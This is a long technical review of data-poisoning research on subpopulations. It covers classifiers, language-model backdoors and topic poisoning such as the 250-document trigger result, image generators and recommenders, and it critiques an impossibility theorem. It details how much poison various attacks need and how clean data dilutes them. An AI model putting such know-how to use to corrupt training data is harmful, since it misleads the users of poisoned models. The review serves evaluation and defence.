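A neural network can curve its decision boundary around a group that no flat boundary could separate from the rest of the data, and a larger network can presumably do so with less harm to its other predictions. If so, larger models have smaller loss gaps and should be easier to poison.

Gupta and colleagues used 1,626 poisoning runs to test whether larger models are more vulnerable. Their reasoning is based on local dependence, which a later section covers together with their theorem. They flipped the labels of existing training examples in one annotated group at a time. On UCI Adult, they compared logistic regression with networks of various widths and depths. On CivilComments, they compared four language models, from BERT Tiny to DistilBERT, and on CelebA, three image networks with 11, 26 and 45 million parameters.

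With two wrong labels for every right one, average target damage was 89% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA. With equal numbers of wrong and right labels, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero. These are relative differences, so 89% higher could mean 38 points instead of 20.

Larger models often start out more accurate and so have more accuracy to lose. That doesn't fully explain the result, because at the higher poisoning ratio DistilBERT, the larger model, ended up less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 comment groups.

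The most extreme case is a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhism. Poisoning lowered accuracy on this group by 2 percentage points for BERT Tiny and 82 for BERT Medium. With two flipped labels for every unflipped one, about 209 of the 314 comments are labeled "toxic". The training set also has 40 comments about Buddhism that really are toxic, so toxic labels outnumber non-toxic ones by about 250 to 105 among comments on this topic. A model that picks up on the topic is therefore likely to label such comments toxic. BERT Tiny may not have represented the topic separately enough to do so. The differences were smaller for a group of 3,111 toxic comments in the "black" identity category, where no two models differed by more than 22 points.

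Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. For large groups, the models differed by only 2% on CivilComments and 1% on CelebA at high poisoning rates, probably because that much poison affects even an inflexible model. Poisoning had little effect on the smallest groups in any model.

The study's evidence is weakest for images, because it covered only eight or nine CelebA groups and found no effect of model size at the lower ratio. Jagielski and colleagues also found that their label-flipping attacks did more damage to larger models. They suggest that larger models learn boundaries more specific to each group.

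### Models with billions of parameters

Results for modern language models are less clear. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the trend was probably reversed in Google's Gemma-2 family.

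Only one of Gupta and colleagues' three datasets fits their description of this work as a study of backdoors with a single trigger. Another has no trigger. It mixes passages from books with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and the test uses 50 questions about Biden that the models hadn't seen. These questions form a natural group of inputs.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to insert a chosen name, place, year or animal into one kind of text, such as poems. They report no consistent relationship between a model's size and how easily it was poisoned.

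In their own figures, the attack was slightly more successful on larger models. The average success rate over 16 versions of the attack was highest for the two largest models, at 52.2% for Qwen-2-14B and 47.6% for Qwen-2-32B. Gemma-2 was again the exception, with 38.4% at 2 billion parameters and 35.8% at 9 billion. But the attacker's choices mattered more than size. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate.

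Neither study is a close test of subpopulation poisoning, because almost nothing in the training data counteracted the poison. The ordinary training examples in *PoisonForge* come from other tasks, and the book passages in the Biden experiment contain few, if any, fair answers to questions about Biden. The results show how readily models learn a new behaviour from a few examples. In a subpopulation attack, the poison also has to override correct examples of the same kind. It is still unclear whether a 70-billion-parameter model resists that better or worse than a small one.

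### Does group size matter?

Rose and colleagues found no clear link between a group's size and how hard it was to attack. Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups lost more accuracy and that the smallest seemed impossible to attack. Jagielski and colleagues did heavy damage to clusters with well under 200 training examples. The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Victim | Poison | Budget | Groups |
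|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | Linear model | Optimised points, added | Whatever reaches 50% error, counted against the whole training set | Clusters; annotated groups |
| Gupta and colleagues | Logistic regression and neural networks | Labels of existing points, flipped | A fixed ratio within the group | Annotated groups |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Neural networks | Mislabelled points, added | A fixed multiple of the group's size | Clusters; annotated groups |

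The difference in budgets could explain much of the conflict. When an attacker adds points, attack difficulty equals α·γ, where α is the poisoning rate needed to reach 50% error and γ is the group's weight. Suppose two groups in a training set of 15,000 each require 300 poison points to reach that error, a difficulty of 0.02. If one has 150 members and the other 1,500, the required α is 2 for the small group and 0.2 for the large one. An evaluator who sets α to 1 for both gives the small group half the poison it requires and the large group five times as much. The small group then looks robust and the large one fragile, although both require the same number of poison points. If size really has little effect on that number, larger groups should suffer more in experiments with a fixed α, as Gupta and colleagues found.

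In the Adult dataset, attacking people who have never married took 1,490 poison points, while attacking divorced craft-repair workers took 281. The never-married group is presumably far larger, though, so it may well have needed less poison per member.

Flipping labels could also make small groups harder to attack, because it gives the network fewer examples of the wrong rule than adding points does. The smallest CelebA group has 226 members. To get two wrong labels for every correct one, an attacker would have to flip about 150 labels or add 452 mislabeled points.

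Clusters seem to be easier targets than annotated groups, but Jagielski and colleagues' clusters were also a larger part of their data. One of the worst-hit UTKFace clusters had 29 photographs, or 0.4% of the training set, while the 226 CelebA photographs were 0.14% of theirs.

In one medical study, the correlation between a group's size and its vulnerability changed sign depending on how vulnerability was measured. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and flipped the labels of sick patients in one age or sex group at a time, so that the network would miss their pneumonia. They tried three formulas for vulnerability. Under two of them, smaller groups were more vulnerable, with rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 between vulnerability and size. Under the formula they used for their main results, the correlation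 was +0.34, which could be chance. All three formulas compare the group with the model's overall performance, which includes the group itself. An attack on men, who make up 56% of the training images, therefore also raises the overall error, and how much this affects the result depends on the formula.

### What single targets reveal about prediction

Estimating a loss gap means training models that fail on the group. A predictor that used only a clean model would take less computation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose several such predictors for targeted attacks on single images in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They ran gradient matching attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and poisoned 1% of the training images. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the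 attacks succeeded in every trial and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time, so the average describes few of the targets well.

Their main predictor, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions for an input x across R clean training runs and all E epochs of each:

$$\text{EPA}(x)=\frac{1}{RE}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbb{1}\big[f_{r,e}(x)=y\big]$$

Here f_{r,e} is the model from run r after epoch e, y is the true label, and the term in the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 epochs each. If the true label is unknown, the dominant prediction score replaces it with the label the models predicted most often.

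Two finer measures take account of the wrong label y_adv that the attacker wants. The poisoning distance δ is the length of the shortest single gradient step that makes the clean model predict it:

$$\delta=\min\big\{s>0:\;f\big(x;\,\theta_c-s\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y_{\text{adv}},\theta_c)\big)=y_{\text{adv}}\big\}$$

The budget bound τ is calculated from the model that this step produces. Clean data would shift that model back during training, and τ is a lower bound on the share of poison needed to prevent that.

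EPA separated the extremes well. For planes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 photographs with the highest EPA and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. Clean models often misclassify low-EPA images anyway, which may explain part of that difference. A transfer-learning test is more convincing because it used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. In that test, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA images and 94.7% of low-EPA ones.

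EPA was much less useful in the middle of the range. On 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with success was −0.511 for bullseye polytope and only −0.144 for gradient matching. The pattern sometimes reversed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images and predictions fluctuate for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

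These measures could extend to groups, though Xu and colleagues didn't try this. An evaluator could average EPA over a group's members to distinguish a group that every run learned early from one that the model kept getting wrong until late in training. Rose and colleagues found clean accuracy uninformative, but they measured it on a finished model, where it was often 100%. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, EPA predicted poisoning success but the finished model's confidence did not. The budget bound τ is conceptually closer to the loss gap, because it also reflects the resistance of the clean data.

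Theoretical work also links vulnerability to how hard an input is to learn. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs k clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/k poison points in a training set of N. If they are right, inputs that take many examples to learn would be the easiest to poison.

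The conjecture concerns one input at a time. Each member of a group might be easy to attack with its own poison even if no single poison set works on all of them. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) makes this point about attacks on a whole distribution. When Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching with 500 poison images against 30 random targets from one class, it succeeded on only 7.2% of them. Xu and colleagues used the same number of poison images and had a 79% success rate on single planes. The set-ups weren't identical, but a tenfold difference suggests that single-target scores can greatly overstate the danger to a group.

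### How to rank groups for testing

Xu and colleagues advise people who evaluate attacks to report success on the hardest targets, and defenders to protect the easiest. Someone assessing a pipeline is in the defender's position and should look for the most vulnerable groups. A reasonable procedure is the following:

1. List the annotated groups whose failure would matter, and add clusters from the model's own representation. Set aside groups on which the clean model already fails, which need attention regardless of any attacker, and groups with too few test examples to measure.
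2. Train the clean model several times, record its predictions on held-out examples after every epoch, and average EPA within each group. This is a rough first ranking, with no guarantee that it carries over from single images to groups.
3. For the groups that look most vulnerable, estimate the loss gap. Flip the group's labels at several strengths, retrain, keep the models that misclassify at least half the group, and record how much worse each one fits the clean data. For a linear model or a single trained layer this is cheap. For a deep network it costs about as much as the label-flipping attack, so it makes more sense to run the attack directly.
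4. Attack the highest-ranked groups and a random sample of the others. If the random groups suffer just as much, the ranking isn't working and the evaluator should test more of them.
5. Compare groups at a fixed α and also at a fixed number of poison points. A fixed number is closer to an outsider's real constraint, and a test that only fixes α can make small groups look safer than they are.
6. Use the model that will go into service, at its full size. In the X-ray study, women were the more vulnerable sex with one network and men with two others, though patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group with all three.

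## Poisoning by topic or group in generative models and recommenders

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns classifiers. A chatbot, an image generator or a recommender often has no class labels to flip, but poisoned training data can still make it produce bad output on one topic, or for one group of users, without any trigger. Researchers have found versions of this problem in all three kinds of system, though some studies measure only part of the damage.

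### Damage when there is no correct label

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe attacks with an "identity trigger", in which the attacker leaves the input exactly as it is. They measure success with a function that scores each output between 0 and 1 for the behaviour the attacker wants. If s(M, x) is that score for model M on input x, target damage becomes

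$$\text{Target}=\mathbb{E}\big[s(M_{\text{poisoned}},x)-s(M_{\text{clean}},x)\;\big|\;F(x)=1\big]$$

Fendley and colleagues' attack success rate averages the poisoned model's behaviour without subtracting the clean model's, so it overstates the damage whenever a clean model already shows some of that behaviour.

Collateral damage now includes both spill-over, where the unwanted behaviour appears on other topics, and a general loss of quality. The same formula with F(x) = 0 measures spill-over. An evaluator needs to measure both, because a model trained on false claims about one vaccine might repeat them about other vaccines and still score normally on every benchmark.

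For a recommender, x is a user, and s is 1 if the promoted item appears among that user's top recommendations. For image generators that take no prompt, the evaluator can only compare how often certain features, or combinations of features, appear in the images.

### Text models

The early work targeted instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on instructions paired with good responses. Fendley and colleagues summarise two attacks. In virtual prompt injection, the poisoned model answers questions on a topic as if each one came with a hidden instruction, such as "describe Joe Biden negatively". In the second attack, 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to shift a model's answers, and the slant carried over to questions outside the training examples. Those counts are hard to compare with the classifier results without knowing how many balanced political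 answers the training set contained.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that poisoning 0.001% of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The 4.8% could be relative or in percentage points. The review also calls the test prompts "adversarial", and if that means they were written to draw out harmful answers, the effect on answers to ordinary questions may have been smaller. The unchanged benchmarks are evidence against a general loss of quality, but they can't rule out spill-over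 to other medical topics.

The most detailed results for ordinary prompts come from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They wrote short questions and answers favouring one of two rivals (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) and mixed them into the training text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They tested each model on 20 new question-and-answer pairs per rivalry, checking whether it gave a higher probability to the answer naming the favoured company or to the same answer with the names swapped.

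Clean models favoured the attacker's choice 52% to 55% of the time. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), that share rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points. At 0.001% it rose by 3 to 11. Instruction tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models, leaving rises of 1 to 7 points across all poisoning rates. With 20 test pairs per rivalry, a difference of a point or two could be noise. The results cover only the poisoned rivalries, so they don't show whether the models also came to favour, for example, other French cars.

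### Why 250 documents is not the number for a topic

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent result on poisoning language models, and it concerns triggers. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

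It is tempting to conclude that 250 documents would also be enough to make a model wrong about a disease or a group of people. A simple calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a model can't tell the members of a group apart, and it gives the false answer a probability q for all of them. For every clean example there are α poisoned ones, so the model's average loss on the group is

$$-\frac{\alpha\log q+\log(1-q)}{1+\alpha}$$

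which is lowest at q = α/(1 + α). With equal amounts of poison and clean data, q is 50%. If the clean data on the topic grows twentyfold and the poison doesn't, α falls to 0.05 and q to about 5%. To keep q at 50%, the attacker needs twenty times as much poison.

With a trigger, the clean data contains no examples of the triggered input, so the loss is lowest at q = 1 however large the training set grows. The model still needs enough poisoned examples to learn the rule, which is presumably why 100 documents failed, but it doesn't need more to outweigh clean ones. This fits the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, who trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse an equal number without it. The refusals didn't cancel the poison, because the model could use the trigger to distinguish the two kinds of request.

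*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) comes closest to testing the case without a trigger. The researchers continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. They varied the share of texts that gave a false answer, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

| Share of texts that were false | Equivalent α | Answers that were false |
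|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 5–9% |
| 50% | 1 | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | 9 or no clean texts | over 55%, at most about 64% |

The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match these results. Typically 25% to 35% of answers matched neither the true nor the false option. If we assume 30% and exclude those answers, the false option's share of the rest is about 7–13%, 39–47% and 79–91%, not far from what the formula predicts. Clean data on the same fact clearly counteracted the poisoned data. But the models had already learned these facts in their original training, so α here accounts for only the newer part of the clean data.

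Churina and colleagues also found that the poison did a lot of damage beyond its targets. They write in their abstract that overall performance did not degrade, but scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell severely at every level of poison they tested, and much further than in control runs without false statements. Two alignment benchmarks mostly held steady, and scores on a logic benchmark improved in the 7-billion-parameter model, for no obvious reason. Late in training, some poisoned models still gave the false answer but justified it with repetitive loops or fragments. The training texts covered only the 52 facts, so these results may not predict side effects well when poison is a tiny part of a varied dataset.

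### When a topic behaves like a trigger

The argument against a constant count depends on clean data that contradicts the poison, and some topics have little of it. The experiments by Graf and colleagues allow a rough check. They report poison as a share of training tokens, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the absolute amounts can be estimated. The table pairs runs with nearly the same amount of poison but very different amounts of clean text.

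| Model | Poison tokens | All training tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 260,000 | 2.6 billion | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million parameters | 284,000 | 28 billion | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million parameters | 2.6 million | 2.6 billion | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million parameters | 2.8 million | 28 billion | +17.6 | +2.7 |

Before instruction tuning, eleven times as much clean text made almost no difference to the poison's effect. So a roughly constant number of poisoned examples seems to be enough here, even without a trigger. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would hide some of the dilution. But the more likely reason is that ordinary web text doesn't settle whether Citroën is better than Renault, so the clean models showed little preference for the poison to override.

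For a text model, then, it makes sense to count only the clean passages that answer the same question differently when working out α. A popular topic can still contain questions that hardly anyone has answered, and an evaluator who tests only well-known facts will miss them. (Being well known isn't a reliable protection either. In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.)

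Two later studies show that the count isn't constant for all triggers either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), both 250 and 2,500 documents had at most a negligible effect after post-training, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. When Qwen3-8B trained on 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones, it gave the attacker's response to 92% of prompts with the trigger. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, it did so for at most 4%. When there were few poisoned examples, though, clean data could weaken the effect.

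### Image generators

Nightshade, a 2024 attack on text-to-image generators, targets a single concept, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. As in a subpopulation attack, the attacker has to outweigh only the clean images of that concept. The damage also spread to related concepts.

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, attack generators that take no prompt. Their aim is to link two features that have little to do with each other while leaving each one as common as before. If P₀₁ is the share of training images with only the second feature, P₁₀ the share with only the first, and so on, the attack changes the shares to

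$$P_{00}+\varepsilon,\quad P_{01}-\varepsilon,\quad P_{10}-\varepsilon,\quad P_{11}+\varepsilon$$

The total for each feature stays the same because every gain has a matching loss. In CelebA, 13% of the images show men with high cheekbones and 29% show men without them. At its strongest, the attack replaces all the images of men without high cheekbones with images of women without them. To keep both totals unchanged, it also replaces an equal number of images of women who have high cheekbones with images of men who do. The share of men who have high cheekbones then rises from 31% to 100%.

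The generators reproduced much of this. The correlation between the two features in generated images went from −0.14 to 0.44 for one model and from −0.06 to 0.16 for the other. But the attack replaced 58% of the training images, far more than any subpopulation attack described so far. In tests with another pair of features, open mouths and lipstick, the effect became statistically significant only when the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data. The attacker also knows the training set and can replace its contents.

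Mohus and colleagues found no significant change in how often each feature appeared, and take this as evidence that the attack is stealthy. But their test was weak, because results varied so much between training runs that comparing ten models of each kind could easily miss a sizeable change. In the example they print, the rate of high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% across the 20 clean and poisoned generators, compared with about 45% in the training data.

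### Recommenders

Attackers have an obvious commercial motive to target particular groups of a recommender's users. *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of promoting health supplements to older people, whom an attacker might identify by their purchases of medicines and walking canes. The attacker chooses a list of items, and the target group is the users who have interacted with all of them. The recommender uses federated learning, with users' devices as the participants. A few malicious participants estimate how the model represents target users and other users, then send updates that move the promoted items closer to the target users and further from the others.

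The table shows the share of users who had a promoted item among their top recommendations.

| Dataset | Malicious users | Target users, top 5 | Other users, top 5 | Other users, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam (games) | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

The attack hardly changed the general quality of recommendations. On MovieLens-1M, a standard measure of how often a suitable film appears in the top ten was 7.83% without the attack and 7.85% with it. Earlier attacks were much less selective. One of them, A-hum, put the promoted items in every user's top five on that dataset.

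Still, 6% of the users outside a small target group can be more people than the whole group. On Steam, the scores of the competing attacks are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the target group had about 61 of the 3,753 users. If so, about 230 users outside the group also had a promoted game in their top five, nearly four times as many as inside it. Yan and colleagues attribute this spill-over to overlapping tastes, since younger people buy medicines too. Attacks on classifiers are limited by the same difficulty of separating the target group from everyone else.

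The attackers in *Spattack* control the updates they send, as in the green-car attack, and can see the shared model throughout training. Someone who could only add false purchase histories would have less power, and these experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain.

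## What the impossibility theorem proves and what it assumes

Jagielski and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of data and training, a limited number of poison points is always enough to make the learner fail on some group. They present this as an impossibility result for defences. The short proof contains two small errors that do little damage to the result. The assumptions matter more, because some of them can fail in real pipelines, and a defence can work only where they do.

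### The model

The model divides all possible inputs into k groups that don't overlap. Group i makes up a share γᵢ of the data, so the whole distribution is

$$\mathcal{D}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,\mathcal{D}_i,\qquad \gamma_1+\dots+\gamma_k=1$$

Labels are 0 or 1, and a member of group i has label 1 with probability pᵢ. If pᵢ is 0.95, 5% of the group's members have label 0, because of labelling errors or real variation. The learner has access to each input's group, but not to the shares or the probabilities.

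The learner picks one label for each group and predicts it for every member, so a gender classifier would have to treat older men and older women as separate groups. The learner is locally dependent if its choice for a group depends only on the training labels inside that group. Jagielski and colleagues also assume that it minimises 0-1 loss, which counts wrong predictions. Such a learner predicts the most common training label in each group.

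### Why good learners might work like this

The model is a simplified version of one in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). Feldman built the original to explain why large neural networks fit almost every label in their training data, including wrong ones, even though textbook theory treats this as a mistake.

Feldman explains that natural data have a long tail of rare groups, so a training set of n examples contains many groups exactly once. Some of these groups make up about 1/n of all data, and memorising the label of that one example improves predictions for the whole group. Others are so rare that memorising their labels doesn't improve accuracy. One example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so a learner has to memorise both to be accurate on the first kind.

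Feldman also calculates the cost of not memorising. Each such single example that the learner gets wrong adds on average

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^2(1-\gamma)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(1-\gamma)^{n-1}\big]}$$

to its error rate, where the averages run over the possible group weights. This is the expected weight of a group, given that it appeared exactly once. In Feldman's example there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 groups, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their group. A learner that ignores them in a ten-class task loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%.

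The same reasoning applies to false labels. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. A learner that does well on rare groups must therefore learn the label of a lone example, even if an attacker supplied it. Feldman points out that when a group has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, so an attacker has to outnumber them.

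Some evidence supports the theory. Feldman cites experiments with differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. This training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. In Feldman's later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised examples from the training data also significantly reduced accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps models deal with new combinations of rare features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

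Feldman's results require coupling, meaning that a learner's prediction for a training example is correlated with its prediction for a random member of the same group. Nearest-neighbour methods plausibly satisfy this condition, as do linear classifiers in many dimensions if the groups are sufficiently uncorrelated. Feldman thinks deep networks probably do too. Jagielski and colleagues count the nearest-neighbour methods and linear classifiers as locally dependent and suggest that neural networks are as well. This claim is slightly stronger than coupling, because coupling allows labels in one group to affect predictions in another. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses 15 neighbours must include some from outside any group with ten members.

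### A guarantee for small amounts of poison

The model also draws on a positive result from *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019). The paper studies data that form tight clusters of similar size, with one correct label per cluster. It proves that a wide network with a single hidden layer, trained with early stopping, predicts the correct label throughout every cluster, provided that the share of wrong labels in each cluster is at most one-eighth of the gap between label values. For labels of −1 and 1 the gap is 2, so the network tolerates up to a quarter wrong labels. If all the wrong labels come from added poison, this limit corresponds to α = 1/3.

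Jagielski and colleagues cite this result as showing that some neural networks are locally dependent. But the result covers only clusters in which at most a quarter of the labels are wrong, while their attack makes at least half of a group's labels wrong. So the result doesn't establish how the network would behave under the attack. For a group with clean labels, neither theorem covers values of α between 1/3 and 1. The guarantee also doesn't cover rare groups, because it requires clusters of similar size.

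### The theorem and its proof

The theorem guarantees that, for any dataset of n examples from the mixture, there is a set of at most n/k poison points after which the learner returns the same classifier as before with probability below 1/2. If the smallest group has weight γ, fewer than 2γn points are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−γn/2).

The proof constructs the attack:

1. Find the group with the fewest training examples. The k groups share n examples, so the smallest has at most n/k.
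2. Copy every example in that group, reverse the label on each copy, and add the copies to the training set.
3. The group now contains as many 0s as 1s, so its labels no longer favour the original answer. No other group has changed.
4. For the second part, consider the group with weight γ. Its number of training examples follows a binomial distribution with mean γn, and it rarely exceeds twice that mean. The smallest group in the dataset can't be larger than this one.

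As stated, the theorem is weaker than its title, "Impossibility of Defenses", suggests. It covers only learners that minimise errors on the poisoned data, so it doesn't cover a pipeline that first removes suspicious examples. But the proof contains a more general idea, that no learner can tell whether the original or the flipped labels are correct.

Two different attacks on a group of ten training examples can leave the developer with the same training set. In case A, the group's correct label is 1, and the attacker adds ten copies labelled 0. In case B, the correct label is 0, and the attacker adds ten copies labelled 1. Everything else is the same. In both cases the developer receives each of the ten inputs once with each label, so the training sets are identical. Whatever the developer does with the data, including filtering it, the final model predicts 1 for the group with the same probability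 q in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in case A and q in case B. These add up to 1, so in at least one case the model is wrong at least half the time.

This argument assumes that both worlds are possible and that the developer has no information apart from the training set. It does not require local dependence or 0-1 loss.

Exact copies with opposite labels would be easy to find, but the defender still wouldn't know which label is right. The attacker can also avoid copies by using other members of the group. The two training sets then have the same distribution instead of being identical, and the conclusion still holds.

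### Two errors in the proof

The attack as written produces an exact tie. Suppose the group has *a* examples with the majority label and *b* with the minority label. The reversed copies add *b* majority labels and *a* minority labels, so the group ends up with *a* + *b* of each. A learner that minimises 0-1 loss may then output either label. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps its original answer with probability exactly 1/2, but the theorem requires a probability below 1/2. A fixed rule for breaking ties could preserve the original answer every time.

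An attacker who wants a definite change should add only minority labels, and needs

$$m=a-b+1$$

| Majority labels (a) | Minority labels (b) | Reversed copies | Result of copying | Points needed for a definite change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 to 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 to 10 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 to 10 | 5 |

The repair adds one poison point if the group's labels are all the same, and otherwise reduces the number of poison points the attack needs. It also handles a group with no training examples, where copying adds no points but one poison point can decide the vote. For the two-worlds argument, however, the attacker wants a tie.

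The other error is in the probability. The standard Chernoff bound, which limits how often a sum of independent events far exceeds its mean μ, is

$$\Pr[X>(1+t)\mu]<\exp\left(-\frac{t^2\mu}{2+t}\right)$$

Jagielski and colleagues print 2t in the denominator instead of 2 + t. With t = 1 and μ = γn, the correct formula gives exp(−γn/3), not exp(−γn/2).

Their worked example has n = 1,000 training examples, k = 5 groups and a smallest weight of γ = 0.01. The first part of the theorem gives an attack of 200 points, because the smallest of five groups can't have more than a fifth of the data. The second part gives 20 points, because the smallest group has only ten members on average. They calculate a probability of over 99.3% that 20 points are enough, but the corrected bound lowers this to about 96.4%.

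Chernoff bounds are conservative, however. The exact binomial probability that the group has at most 20 members is about 99.8%. The probability that it has at most 19, which leaves one point to break a tie, is about 99.7%. So the 20-point attack works about as reliably as claimed, although the paper's formula doesn't prove it. In general, about 2γn points suffice with probability at least 1 − exp(−γn/3), and n/k + 1 points always suffice.

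### The extension to any group

Gupta and colleagues extended the theorem from the smallest group to any group, for an attacker who flips existing labels. If a group's labels all start out the same, flipping more than half of them is enough. Gupta and colleagues state that an attack with 2γᵢn flips makes the learner misclassify group i with probability 1 − exp(−9γᵢn/5).

The budget is oddly large, because a group with weight γᵢ has only about γᵢn labels to flip. It is meant to cover the unlikely case in which the group has four times its expected size. In the example above, the budget is 20 flips for a group with about ten members, although six would normally be enough.

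The theorem's stated probability can't be right for very rare groups. If a group has no training examples, the attacker has no labels to flip. When γᵢ is 1/n, this happens about 37% of the time, but the formula gives a failure probability of at most 17%. The result holds well enough for groups with at least a few dozen expected members. An attacker who can add points doesn't need the group to have any existing examples, so this problem doesn't arise.

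Gupta and colleagues also define a graded version of local dependence. A learner is δ-local if, for every training example x, the distribution of its predictions on x is within δ of the distribution of its predictions on a random member x′ of the same group. With two labels this means

$$\big|\Pr[f(x)=1]-\Pr[f(x')=1]\big|\le\delta$$

where the probabilities include the randomness of training. They say that δ = 0 recovers the original definition, but it allows more than that. A learner that predicts the most common label in the whole dataset for every input has δ = 0, and poisoning one small group wouldn't change its predictions. What makes a learner vulnerable is being able to set each group's label separately, which this definition doesn't require.

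They illustrate the effect of capacity with synthetic points in a plane, divided into 25 groups. Poisoning one group at α = 2 hardly moved the boundary of a logistic regression model, because correctly labelled points in nearby groups held it in place. A two-layer network with 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned group. The theorem covers only δ = 0. Gupta and colleagues expect similar behaviour when δ is small, but don't prove it.

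### What a defence could exploit

The two-worlds argument fails once the developer has some trustworthy information about the group. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their result to purely algorithmic defences without human input and suggesting that a carefully annotated validation set might reveal an attack. If a group's labels contain no natural noise, one trusted label is enough to distinguish world A from world B. If 10% of its labels are naturally atypical, one trusted label gives the right answer 90% of the time. In either case, the developer needs trusted examples from the group under attack.

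General knowledge can also rule out one of the worlds. If an attacker labels a cluster of horse photographs "frog", world B is one in which those animals really are frogs. Thousands of other photographs labelled "horse" are good evidence against that. Ruling out a world is harder with the census data, because a group may well earn much more or less than similar groups. A learner that always predicts from similar groups will resist poison, but it will be wrong about every rare group that really is different, and Feldman calculated the resulting error.

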